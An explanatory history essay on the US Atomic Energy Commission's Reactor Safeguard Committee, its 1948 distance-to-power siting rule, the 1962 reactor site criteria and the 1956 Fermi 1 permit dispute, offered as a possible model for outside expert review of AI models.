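# The 1947 Reactor Safeguard Committee and expert review as a model for AI

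## How the Reactor Safeguard Committee judged reactors, 1947 to 1953

The Reactor Safeguard Committee was a group of outside experts who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on the hazards of its reactors. The AEC built, promoted and regulated nuclear technology from 1947 to 1975. It set up the committee in June 1947, and the physicist Edward Teller chaired the group for all six years of its existence. The committee interests people who write about AI policy because some of them want outside experts to examine powerful AI models before release. Teller's group did something close to that for reactors, before anyone had seen how bad a reactor accident could be.

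### The hazard

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on fissionable material and on the plants that made or used it. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) point out in *Controlling the Atom* that this made reactor safety the government's own problem, because the AEC owned every reactor in the country and had no central regulatory office before 1954. There were no private applicants to license, so a reviewer who objected to a reactor was objecting to a project of the agency that had asked for the review.

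*Atomic Shield*, by Hewlett and Duncan, describes the six members the committee had by early 1948. Teller had studied the risk of accidental chain reactions at the wartime uranium plants, and John Wheeler of Princeton had helped guide work on the first plutonium-producing reactors. Joseph Kennedy was a chemist, Manson Benedict a chemical engineer, Benjamin Holzman an Air Force colonel and meteorologist, and Abel Wolman of Johns Hopkins University a specialist in public health and sanitary engineering. Meteorology and sanitary engineering were relevant because wind and water would carry radioactive material from an accident to the public.

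Fission products are the radioactive fragments of split atoms that build up in reactor fuel. *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy, used the example of a reactor with a thermal power (the heat it produces) of 250,000 kilowatts, enough for about 60,000 kilowatts of electricity. One day after shutdown, such a reactor still holds some 300 million curies of radioactivity, as much as 300 tons of radium. A year of operation makes only about 100 kilograms of fission products, but the paper estimated that this amount could contaminate a layer of air one kilometer deep, over a square 1,000 kilometers on a side, to the highest level then thought tolerable.

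A bomb-like explosion was not the worry. In a runaway, the chain reaction escapes control and the power climbs very fast, but McCullough and colleagues thought that even in the worst designs it would throw parts of the machine about at a few meters per second, which they likened to a car crash. The runaway was dangerous because it could break the reactor open. So could chemical reactions among the hot materials, such as graphite and uranium burning in the cooling air. And fuel could melt after the chain reaction had stopped, because fission products go on giving off heat as they decay. For a reactor that has run for a long time, the authors gave that heat as

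P = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

where P₀ is the normal power and t is the time since shutdown in seconds, from one second onward. The decline is slow. Their 250,000-kilowatt reactor would still produce about 11,000 kilowatts ten seconds after shutdown and about 1,700 a little more than a day later, and if the cooling failed that was enough to wreck the core.

They also argued that protecting the people who live near a reactor was a moral obligation, because those people, unlike the workers, had not knowingly accepted its risks and had no stake in it. Even an accident that killed nobody might force the evacuation of a large city. The paper dates from two years after the original committee ceased to exist, and its figures describe a bigger reactor than the one reviewed at length below, but Teller had already used the same reasoning in his 1948 reports.

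### Trials on paper

Engineers had made cars and aircraft safer by building them, watching them fail and correcting the faults. Teller thought this method couldn't be used for reactors, because one error could endanger a whole city. In a passage that Mazuzan and Walker quote, he concluded that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic."

That led to what Teller called a "simple procedure". The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design safety equipment that would guarantee it could not happen. The members then reviewed the plan and tried to imagine something worse. If they found a plausible accident more serious than any the designers had discussed, they judged the analysis inadequate. If they did not, they could usually advise the AEC that the reactor would be safe enough. The burden of proof thus lay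 with the designers. In *Part II*, Wellock (2014), the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, traces the later idea of the "maximum credible accident" to this exercise. The term meant the worst accident that regulators judged plausible enough to design and site a reactor against. In his account, the designer could either prevent the accident or mitigate it, which was a looser demand than the guarantee Teller remembered.

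The first engineer on the committee rejected its method. He told Teller that safeguards should rest on actual experience, and that reactors were too new for anyone to establish any yet. He resigned after the first meeting, citing the pressure of other duties. His objection was reasonable, because a committee that works on paper can find only the accidents its members can think of, and it has few past failures to check itself against. As late as 1955, McCullough and colleagues wrote that reactors had had essentially no accidents with serious consequences, which left them without statistics. The committee kept using the method because it would otherwise have had to wait for accidents to happen.

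The paperwork became more formal with time. In 1949 the committee issued an outline for designers to follow when they described a reactor's hazards, and by 1951 the AEC required a hazards summary report for every planned reactor. According to Mazuzan and Walker, it had to contain:

- a description of the reactor and its site, with a detailed plan of operation
- the arrangements for fission products and radioactive waste
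- every known hazardous feature, with the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind the designer's assessment of it
- the steps taken to reduce each risk, and an estimate of the release and the damage if they failed
- the drainage, earthquake record and weather of the site, the distribution of people around it, and any vital industrial or defense installations within the possible hazard radius

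AEC staff read the report first and passed it to the committee with their comments. If neither contained anything new or unusual, the committee gave its judgment without a formal meeting. For new types of reactor or major issues, it called in the staff and the contractor to answer questions. The AEC normally wanted the report before it decided on construction, but accepted a preliminary version when the decision could not wait for the details. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) stated in the foreword to one of its hazards reports that the AEC also required approval before a new reactor could operate.

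Wellock's example is the reactor at North Carolina State College, the first in the country outside the AEC. The committee asked the college to address runaways, releases caused by fire, sabotage or earthquake, and leaks in routine use. The college chose a type of reactor whose chain reaction weakens as it heats up, and added interlocks and very dense concrete shielding. The college needed an early answer to commit its money but had no complete design, so the AEC split the approval in two. Construction could begin once the college had dealt with the most important safety questions. The AEC held back the fuel until the college had settled the rest and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953.

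### The limits of its power

The committee advised the AEC's general manager, who ran the agency from day to day. The five commissioners valued its frankness but would not consult it on how to balance safety against the needs of the reactor program. They believed that they could not delegate that decision and should not give the committee's opinions undue weight in it.

In practice, the committee's judgments could be as much about the atomic energy program as about safety. At the end of 1947 it considered a 30,000-kilowatt reactor that General Electric wanted to build near its laboratory at Schenectady, New York. Hewlett and Duncan record that the members became persuaded that a distant site would leave the company operating the reactor when it should be doing research, which would be disastrous for American leadership in atomic energy. They concluded, without enthusiasm, that a site near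 Schenectady might be acceptable.

The committee also had little time for its work. Its members were part-time consultants who met about twenty times between 1947 and 1953, and the AEC had no full-time staff for evaluating reactor hazards until April 1955. Teller recalled that the committee was "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop", and that friends eager for new reactors called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) quotes Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC, crediting the committee with a lasting "willingness to provide candid views" even when they were unwelcome.

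### The high-flux reactor

The best-documented review concerns a high-flux reactor that Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, had partly designed in 1946 and 1947. It was meant to produce as intense a stream of neutrons as practicable for research and materials testing, at a thermal power of 30,000 kilowatts. In December 1947 the AEC decided to concentrate reactor development at Argonne National Laboratory, whose new site was in DuPage County, southwest of Chicago. The high-flux reactor was to be built there too, although its designers had not planned for a site near a city of 4 million people.

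Five of the six members met at Oak Ridge on 8 and 9 February 1948; Wheeler was absent. They had the designers' feasibility report and questioned the designers in person. Their consultant was the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had helped design the reactor's fuel and choose water as its coolant. Few people understood such reactors, so the committee could not easily have found an expert adviser who was uninvolved.

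Teller signed the report on 10 February. It survives as an appendix to the *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee*, which the reactor's steering committee, led by the chemical engineer Stuart McLain, submitted later. Teller and his colleagues separated the hazards of normal operation from those of an accident. They thought the radioactivity in the cooling water was insignificant if the operators kept to the planned precautions. They said they lacked the information to judge the radioactive argon from the chimney, and asked for a further study. They were more worried about the chemical plant that would reprocess the fuel, and wanted it somewhere remote. The plant might hold several million curies and its waste tanks ten times as much, and a leak into surface water could endanger cities 50 miles away or farther.

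The committee then turned to accidents and quickly dismissed the possibility of a violent nuclear explosion. The energy released would be less than that of one kilogram of TNT, too little even to boil away the water in the reactor, and without water the chain reaction could not continue. Loss of cooling water was the most serious case. A break below the level of the fuel could leave the fuel dry, and decay heat would then surely melt it. An hour after shutdown the reactor would still contain about 35 million curies of fission products. About 9 million of those might be gases and could escape into the air.

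To judge whether that was too much, the committee compared the high-flux reactor with a 1,000-kilowatt reactor at Argonne that it had accepted in January, with limits on the plutonium and fission products inside. The high-flux reactor would hold about thirty times the fission products. The members granted that good design and careful operation could make a release very unlikely, but they did not estimate the probability. They thought a release, "no matter how improbable", would be a very serious hazard to the whole Chicago area, and that the prevailing winds increased the danger. They were not convinced that DuPage County was a proper site.

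The committee also asked for changes to the reactor itself. John Huffman, one of the designers, summarized the requests that June: an assured supply of water after shutdown, if necessary by flooding the building; some means of holding in the air of the building or the system; and a limit on the initial power. The second request is an early call for containment, a gas-tight structure that holds in fission products after an accident.

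Huffman replied with calculations. He argued that ten seconds after shutdown, natural circulation would cool the fuel without pumps as long as water still covered it, and that a little boiling would cool it if circulation failed. At Argonne, laboratory director Walter Zinn heated a mock fuel element in a tank of water with good results, and Teller came to watch one of the tests. By then Teller was both reviewing the reactor and consulting on a 10,000-kilowatt version that might suit Argonne.

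When the committee met in Washington in September 1948, it had already decided that 30,000 kilowatts was unsafe at DuPage, and it took no action on Huffman's proposals. Teller said it was unlikely to recommend more than 1,000 kilowatts at Argonne. It might go higher if designers first demonstrated better automatic safety devices, which Huffman took to mean building a 1,000-kilowatt reactor to prove the devices that such a reactor would need. The only other reason to go higher would be a directive from the AEC that the international situation called for more risk. In the same session, the members declared themselves "most enthusiastically in favor" of a large, remote proving ground.

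### Who chose Idaho

Zinn, like the committee, wanted the reactor away from Chicago. He had thought Argonne too close for a 30,000-kilowatt reactor before the committee met on it, and in April 1948 he argued for a remote testing station. In June the committee drew up a rule tying the amount of land around a reactor to its power, and in July Zinn told the AEC that no existing site satisfied the committee's criteria. He did not complain about this, writing that for a country with so much land and money, a very conservative attitude to safety was "not an unnecessary luxury."

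The General Advisory Committee, the AEC's panel of senior scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, reluctantly accepted the safety case in April and asked for both a redesign to suit the Argonne site and a search for a proving ground. In October its members complained that Teller's group had exaggerated the consequences of an accident and perhaps held back reactor development without good reason. The general manager, Carroll Wilson, had seen no hurry in September to acquire land for a proving ground, perhaps 400,000 acres. The day Wilson circulated his doubts, Robert Bacher, the only scientist among the first commissioners, told his colleagues that the Safeguard Committee's restrictions made a proving ground imperative. Within about two weeks Wilson had added one to his plan, which the AEC approved on 10 November.

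The committee had much less to do with the choice of Idaho. It preferred Fort Peck, Montana, but a Detroit engineering firm compared the two sites for the AEC and favored the one near Pocatello, Idaho. After reviewing reports on earthquakes, weather and terrain, the committee found Idaho acceptable on 17 February 1949, and the AEC approved it the next day. INL's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the laboratory that grew up there, credits the committee's advice with ending two years of indecision at the AEC. Hewlett and Duncan's fuller account supports the narrower claim that the committee made Chicago untenable for a reactor of that size, which gave Zinn and Bacher the argument they needed. The commissioners made the decision, and the engineering firm steered them to Idaho.

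Work on the reactor, now called the Materials Testing Reactor, began there in May 1950. Construction was already under way when McLain's steering committee submitted its *Supplementary Report*, which it wrote using the committee's 1949 outline. The designers had added features to keep water over the fuel. Only a few hundred people lived in the nearby settlements of Howe and Arco, few enough to evacuate in an emergency. The steering committee judged the danger to them extremely small, but it still wanted tests on a mock-up to learn how the reactor would respond to sudden large changes in its chain reaction.

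### The second committee and the merger

By then the AEC had decided it needed separate advice on where to put reactors. It created an Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems to weigh the technical hazards against matters such as population density, property values, and water and earthquake risk. McCullough and colleagues date this committee to 1949. Mazuzan and Walker put it in the fall of 1950, and the NRC's *ACRS History* also gives late 1950, which is probably right.

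The two groups were soon working on the same questions, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). By 1955 the membership had widened to include men from chemical and oil companies and from the Travelers insurance company. Benedict, Wolman and Teller were still members, with Teller serving as an ordinary member under the chairman, C. Rogers McCullough.

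## The formula that tied distance to power, and what replaced it

### The rule of 1948

The rule that the Reactor Safeguard Committee drew up in 1948 set the exclusion distance, the radius around a reactor within which the operator controls the land and the public may not live. Mazuzan and Walker give it as

R = 0.01 × √P

where R is the radius in miles and P is the thermal power in kilowatts. The committee based this rule of thumb on the worst accident it could postulate. Half of the reactor's fission products would escape in a cloud, with no containment to hold them back, because the early government reactors had none. The members allowed for the weather and for the time people would need to get away. They then chose the radius so that someone at the boundary would receive 300 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) over the whole body.

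A person who received that dose within a short time would develop radiation sickness and might die within weeks. About 400 roentgens would kill roughly half of those exposed. Most people at the boundary would probably survive the accident, but many would be seriously ill.

Mazuzan and Walker do not explain the square root. It probably comes from the way a cloud thins out, though this is an inference. A drifting cloud spreads sideways and upward, and if its width and height both grow in proportion to the distance, the dose falls with the square of the distance. The dose also rises with the amount of fission products released, and so with the reactor's power. Together these give

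D = k × P / R²

where D is the dose at distance R, and k combines the weather, the fraction released and the time of exposure. Setting D at 300 roentgens and solving for R gives a constant times √P, and the committee's constant of 0.01 corresponds to a k of 0.03. A later diffusion equation, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961), has the same form except for a weather term, n, which makes the concentration fall with distance to the power 2 − n. With n at zero the result is the square root. For bad weather the AEC set n at 0.5, and then the radius grows with the two-thirds power of P, so large reactors need more land than the square root suggests.

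Under the 1948 rule, a 10-megawatt reactor needs a radius of 1 mile, and quadrupling the power doubles the radius. A reactor of 3,000 megawatts thermal, which delivers about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, needs a radius of 17.3 miles, a circle covering some 940 square miles. The area required is proportional to power, at about a fifth of an acre per kilowatt of heat. Power was a convenient basis for the rule because designers knew it before construction. AI developers can likewise estimate training computation, the basis of compute thresholds, before training begins.

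The formula gives a radius of only 1.7 miles for the 30,000-kilowatt reactor that the committee had opposed near Chicago. The committee had worried about the whole Chicago area, far beyond that radius. It called the land just outside the boundary the hazard area, and described the danger there as real but small enough for any individual resident to tolerate. People could live there, but the area should not contain a large or industrially important population center.

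The committee refused to give a formula for the outer edge of the hazard area. The hazard depended on the reactor's type and power and on the local weather, terrain, water and earthquake risk, and these local conditions could make it greater in one direction than in another. For the area inside the boundary, the committee assumed an accident would happen and asked how far away people had to be. Outside it, the committee relied on good design and careful operation to make a major accident improbable, though it had no statistics to prove that they would.

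### From distance to containment

The AEC placed its large reactors at Hanford, Savannah River and Idaho mainly because those sites were isolated. The reactors it built closer to cities needed protection besides distance. General Electric enclosed one of these, the Submarine Intermediate Reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany, in a large steel containment. Mazuzan and Walker call this a major safety precedent. A gastight concrete building at Argonne followed. Westinghouse then included containment in its design for the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, and almost every later American power reactor had it, except some gas-cooled reactors and a few experimental ones at remote sites.

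Utilities strongly preferred this arrangement because they had to pay for transmission lines and wanted nuclear plants as close as possible to their customers. McCullough and colleagues acknowledged in their 1955 Geneva paper that a remote site was the simplest protection for the public but often made a power reactor uneconomic. They trusted containment partly because they expected that in many designs even a serious accident would do little mechanical damage outside the reactor's shield. A gastight building could then hold the fission products for a time before operators released them through scrubbers and a high stack. Some reactors would need a building strong enough to serve as a pressure vessel.

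In March 1956 Commissioner Willard Libby set out the new policy in a letter to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who had asked whether isolating reactors might be wiser. Libby wrote that no reactor was absolutely safe and that low population density was desirable. But the AEC would accept a reactor near a densely populated area if a review showed that the containment would not release a significant amount of radioactive material. Reactors would always be a "reasonable distance" from major centers. The AEC had no standard for how much distance a given containment could replace, so it judged each site separately.

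A small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, showed how difficult that was. In 1958 the applicant calculated that if the whole core melted, a person who stayed at the boundary for eight hours would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid, which is at particular risk because it collects radioactive iodine. The rem is a unit of dose, close to the roentgen for this kind of radiation. The AEC staff and the ACRS both thought that accepting this figure might set far too lax a standard. The ACRS still recommended the site, on condition that the containment met its specified leakage rate and the operator acquired more land. It admitted that it was relaxing its earlier practice on distance.

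The commissioners then asked the committee to compare Elk River with three sites it had already approved. During the discussion, one member pointed out that the committee had always assumed the accident would happen and had never analyzed its probability. The members considered whether they could accept serious exposure of a limited number of people, about twenty-five at Elk River, and reached no conclusion. They told the AEC that their judgments had been consistent, but the commissioners wanted something more formal.

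### Putting numbers in writing

Clifford Beck, who headed the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, produced a list of siting factors. The AEC published it as a proposed rule in May 1959, although the ACRS had already resisted fixed distances. The proposed rule suggested an exclusion distance of at least a quarter of a mile for any reactor, and half to three-quarters of a mile for a large one. It also suggested placing reactors several miles from the nearest town, and large ones 10 to 20 miles from large cities.

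Industry objected too, with some finding the proposal too vague and others too rigid. At a meeting of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison asked, "Is Dresden a large power reactor?" Dresden was his own company's plant, and it would look small beside the plants to come. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison did not want to be "tied down to figures which may quickly become outdated". Others feared that the public would treat the distances as fixed, whatever the AEC said about flexibility. The Forum resolved that it was too early for a firm rule, and the AEC withdrew the proposal.

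The lack of a rule also caused trouble. Officials in Jamestown, New York, discussed a small reactor with the AEC in 1959, and the AEC's staff informally turned down their site. The officials complained that the AEC had applied requirements that did not exist when the talks began. Their congressman took an interest, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, pressed for written criteria. In April 1960, McCullough told the Joint Committee that his own committee had held back from writing criteria because it feared they would acquire "a sanctity beyond their value". He agreed that it was now time to write them.

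McCullough's own subcommittee had been drafting numerical limits that same month. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Minutes of the Environmental Subcommittee Meeting* (1960) contain a draft that limited how many people an accident could expose. It assumed that all the fission products would disperse inside the outermost container and then leak out at the guaranteed rate. The number of people receiving 200 to 450 rem could not exceed a tenth of the reactor's thermal power in megawatts, and the number receiving 50 to 200 rem could not exceed the full megawatt figure. For a 600-megawatt reactor, the limits were 60 and 600 people. The draft thus allowed a larger reactor to injure more people, but it openly addressed the question the committee had left unanswered over Elk River. The subcommittee did not want to recommend these limits as final until a study had compared them with the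 sites already approved. It also stressed that they had no legal force.

The committee's main objection to the draft Beck completed later in 1960 was that it would have legal force. Its chairman, Leslie Silverman, wrote to the commissioners that no experiment or operating record could prove the numbers accurate. He warned that a regulation would give the public a false impression of certainty, discourage work on better limits and make applicants less alert to unforeseen problems at a site. The committee suggested that Beck publish his method in technical journals instead. Beck agreed that the numbers were partly arbitrary but thought they were better than a process with no published basis. He also expected a regulation to encourage research, because applicants would work harder to "beat the system" by proving that their own reactors deserved better figures, though neither he nor the committee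 had evidence on this point.

They settled on calling the document a guide. The committee let the AEC publish it for comment in February 1961. It included a worked example, which members wanted clearly marked as an example and "not as gospel".

### The 1962 criteria

Beck's method started from the maximum credible accident, meaning the single credible equipment failure or operating error that would cause the most hazardous release. The regulators chose it as a middle position between planning for the worst conceivable accident, which would have allowed only sites hundreds of miles from populated areas, and trusting safety equipment to cope with anything, which would have allowed any site. For the water-cooled reactors that most utilities wanted, the maximum credible accident was the complete rupture of a large coolant pipe. The coolant would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and some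 of the fission products would escape into the containment. The metal cladding around the fuel and the coolant piping would both have failed, but the regulators assumed that the containment would hold.

*Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) assumed that all of the noble gases, half of the halogens (the group that includes iodine) and 1 percent of the solids would reach the containment, together about 15 percent of the total radioactivity. Half of that iodine would stick to surfaces inside, and the remaining material would leak out with the building's air at 0.1 percent a day. The method then assumed unfavorable weather to calculate the distance at which the dose fell to the chosen level.

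The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), published on 12 April, used three distances:

- The exclusion area had to be large enough that a person at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- The low population zone surrounded it. A person at its outer edge could receive no more than the same doses during the entire passage of the cloud. People could live in this zone if there was a reasonable chance of evacuating or sheltering them in time.
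- The population center distance, from the reactor to the nearest densely populated center of more than about 25,000 people, had to be at least one and one-third times the distance to the edge of the low population zone.

The 25 rem corresponded to the dose that a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime in an accident. The thyroid limit of 300 rem used the same number as the 1948 rule, but it applied to one gland and had a much weaker basis. The AEC's director of biology and medicine told the ACRS that no generally accepted figure existed. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge argued that the usual ratio between thyroid and whole-body limits justified only 150 rem. The AEC kept 300, and stated that neither the 25 rem nor the 300 rem limit was an acceptable emergency dose for the public. Both were reference values for comparing sites, and both still appear in the federal regulations, as reproduced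 by FindLaw.

Industry heavily influenced the final text. The AEC moved the worked example into the separate paper by DiNunno and colleagues and copied whole sections from a redraft by the Forum, which wanted more credit for engineering and less emphasis on distance. In the 1961 version, the AEC had said that uncertainty about reactors of new and unproven design would mean more isolated sites, but the 1962 text allowed either isolation or engineered features to make up for the lack of experience.

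### What the AEC gained and gave up

Mazuzan and Walker compare the criteria with three reactors the AEC had already approved. The table adds the radius the 1948 formula would give for each reactor.

| Reactor | Thermal power (megawatts) | Exclusion distance, 1948 rule (miles) | Exclusion distance, 1962 criteria (miles) | Actual exclusion distance (miles) | Actual distance to population center (miles) |
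|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Illinois | 630 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Indian Point, New York | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 17 |
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 20 |

The close match between the criteria and the actual distances is weak evidence that the criteria were right, because the AEC had designed them to reflect its past decisions. DiNunno and colleagues said their method gave distances generally consistent with practice at the time. The AEC did gain a published procedure that applicants could follow and critics could dispute, which Jamestown had lacked.

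The shorter distances came from the containment. At a leak rate of 0.1 percent a day, only about one part in 12,000 of the air in the building escapes in two hours, whereas the 1948 committee had assumed that half of all the fission products would escape. The radiation limit had not been relaxed, since the whole-body limit was a twelfth of the dose that the 1948 committee had assumed at its boundary. For a reactor of 1,000 megawatts thermal, the 1961 example gave an exclusion distance of 0.53 miles, compared with 10 miles under the old rule, and put the edge of the low population zone at 10 miles. People could now live on land that the old rule would have kept empty, provided they could be moved or sheltered in time.

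Distance still protects people when the equipment fails. If the containment at that reactor broke open and half the fission products escaped, a person 10 miles away would receive 300 roentgens. A person 0.53 miles away would receive roughly 350 times as much, assuming that dose falls with the square of distance. The AEC knew that accidents worse than the maximum credible one were conceivable. It added the population center distance partly to protect large towns from them, but this did little for people who lived closer to the reactor.

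DiNunno and colleagues believed that their assumptions as a whole made the distances longer than a more accurate calculation would. For example, they did not count the effect of water sprays or air filters, which they thought could cut the airborne material by a factor of 10 to 1,000. But they also called their results "approximations, sometimes relatively poor ones", and said that in any given case nobody knew how cautious the assumed release was. The 1948 rule had also rested on judgment, but it did not require anyone to predict how a building would perform in an accident that had never happened.

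At Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, the exclusion distance was 0.3 miles, which fell short even of the new criteria. The regulators accepted it because they believed the reactor's double containment made up for the shorter distance, although the criteria contained no formula for trading containment against distance.

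## What happened when the committee's advice was unwelcome

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It also made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating the new industry, as Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom*. When the ACRS doubted that a private reactor was safe, its advice was therefore unwelcome to both the company and the AEC, which had asked for it. The sharpest conflict was over a reactor in Michigan in 1956.

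### A fast breeder near Detroit

The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) was a consortium of utilities headed by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison. It wanted to build a reactor with an electrical output of 100 megawatts at Lagoona Beach, on the shore of Lake Erie. The site was seven miles from Monroe, a city of 20,000 people, and about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo.

The reactor, later called Fermi 1, was a fast breeder. Most reactors use a material such as water to slow the neutrons that split the fuel. A fast breeder has no such material, and its surplus neutrons turn uranium 238, which is not a fuel, into plutonium fuel, so the reactor can make at least as much fuel as it consumes. The coolant was liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but can burn in air and explode on contact with water.

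The design drew on Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I), a small reactor that Argonne had operated in Idaho since 1951. Argonne's scientists had found that under some conditions EBR-I's chain reaction grew stronger as the core heated up. Designers want it to weaken instead, so that a surge in power checks itself. On 29 November 1955 the scientists ran an experiment in which they raised the power slowly and cut the flow of coolant drastically. They knew the fuel might melt and planned to shut the reactor down quickly. Because of a misunderstanding, the operator used the slow, motor-driven control rods. The chief scientist saw this and hit the fast shutdown control himself. The incident took less than two seconds, but part of the core melted. Mazuzan and Walker report that later analysis found that the fuel rods had bowed in the heat and strengthened the chain reaction.

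### The letter of 6 June 1956

An ACRS subcommittee led by Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor of engineering and applied physics, had been meeting with the company since March 1955. At first the subcommittee was satisfied that the company could build at Lagoona Beach without testing a prototype at a remote site. The full committee was more cautious and told the company in June 1955 that experiments had to confirm the calculations. The company applied for a construction permit in January 1956, and the committee met on 3 June to consider it.

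Three days later McCullough, the committee's chairman, wrote to Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager. He said the reactor went further beyond existing knowledge than any other reactor of comparable power that industry had proposed. The committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could operate it there without endangering the public. The committee thought it was "impossible to say" whether experiments could supply that information before the reactor was due to start.

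The committee had two main technical worries. The first was that the new design might share EBR-I's instability, whose cause nobody had yet established, and the committee wanted a clear demonstration that this could not happen. The second was that melting fuel might come together into a new critical mass and release enough energy to break the containment. The committee asked for experiments on both problems and for faster work on EBR-II, a larger breeder that Argonne was still designing. If the containment experiments were impossible or not reassuring, it said, the AEC should turn EBR-II into a true prototype of the Michigan reactor.

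The members adopted these conclusions unanimously, but some were more hopeful than others. Brooks told the AEC's staff that he belonged to an optimistic minority and that Manson Benedict spoke for the cautious majority. He said he was about 95 percent confident, apparently that the experiments would settle the matter, while some colleagues were as low as 50 percent. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments found.

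Brooks then wrote another letter to put the case for a prototype on the record. He considered the lack of one the only serious safety argument against licensing the reactor. He argued that experiments and theory could answer the questions engineers had already thought to ask, but that a prototype was useful mainly because new technology always produced surprises, many in matters of "apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. The committee's own trials on paper were also limited to questions someone had thought to ask. Brooks added that it was probably unfair to single out the PRDC, because the same objection applied to every industrial reactor program.

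### The decision to build

More than a month before the committee met, the company had set its groundbreaking for 8 August. On 28 June a House subcommittee accused the AEC of letting private companies dawdle. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, replied that he had an invitation to the ceremony and intended to go, although his agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit.

The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee. He was arguing for research money, because the subcommittee had cut the AEC's request from $55 million to $15 million. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, about the letter. Anderson recalled in his memoirs that Murray expected the AEC to ignore the warning.

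Anderson demanded the whole letter. The AEC argued that publishing internal advice would damage the independence of its advisers and make their opinions less useful. Harold Price, who headed the licensing staff, thought publication would make safety reports less candid. He also said his staff and the committee often argued until both were satisfied, so anyone who read one letter alone would misunderstand it. In July the AEC sent Anderson a copy and asked him to keep it "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee returned it. The AEC also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

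In October, the commissioners learned that Price had given the letter to the company in mid-June, so the argument for secrecy no longer held. They released the letter and told the Joint Committee that the request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

Meanwhile Price's staff had recommended a construction permit. The staff agreed that nobody yet knew enough to assure safe operation at the site, but it expected to solve the problems in time. In July the company had promised many of the tests the committee wanted, and the staff believed the containment could hold the maximum credible accident. The remaining questions could wait for the operating license, which the company needed to run the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety. But he feared waiting would delay an important program, and thought the chances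 of solving the problems were very good. He pressed for the word "conditional" in the permit and the press release.

The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. The fifth commissioner, the mathematician John von Neumann, was seriously ill. The vote was probably on Thursday, 2 August 1956, the date given in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026). Mazuzan and Walker date it to Thursday, 1 August, but that day was a Wednesday. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August.

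The committee had questioned whether the reactor could operate safely, but it had not told the AEC to refuse a construction permit, so it was only partly fair for critics to accuse the AEC of ignoring its experts. Brooks wrote that he did not know whether the AEC should issue the permit. He thought the committee should take the most conservative view of the hazard and let the commissioners decide how much risk the program justified. At the meeting, McCullough told Murray that his views had not changed since June. But a week later he assured his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice, and he called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution".

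### The hearing and the courts

Three labor unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit at the end of August. They also favored publicly owned power, which gave them a political reason to object. The AEC granted them a hearing but let construction continue.

The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and gave the public its first chance to hear experts argue about a reactor's safety. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the company, explained that operators could test for instability safely by making the power oscillate at a low level and measuring the response. He said tests at 50 to 100 megawatts of heat would reveal any instability that would occur at 300. Benedict accepted the method but wanted researchers to find the cause of EBR-I's instability before anyone tried it at Lagoona Beach. Four ACRS members testified that they stood by the letter but noted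 that experiments had made progress.

The AEC did not behave like a neutral judge. Price warned AEC consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. In December 1958 it upheld the permit it had issued.

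The unions argued that the law required the AEC to make the same finding of safety before construction as before operation. Once a company had spent its money, they said, it would put irresistible pressure on the AEC to let the reactor operate. A federal appeals court agreed by two to one in June 1960, and added that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near so many people.

On 12 June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. According to the official summary of *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the Court held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. Before construction, the AEC needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could operate safely at the site. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate, and it did not need compelling reasons to approve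 a site near a city. The justices did not rule on whether this reactor was safe. In dissent, Justice William Douglas repeated the unions' point about money, writing that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

### What Congress changed in 1957

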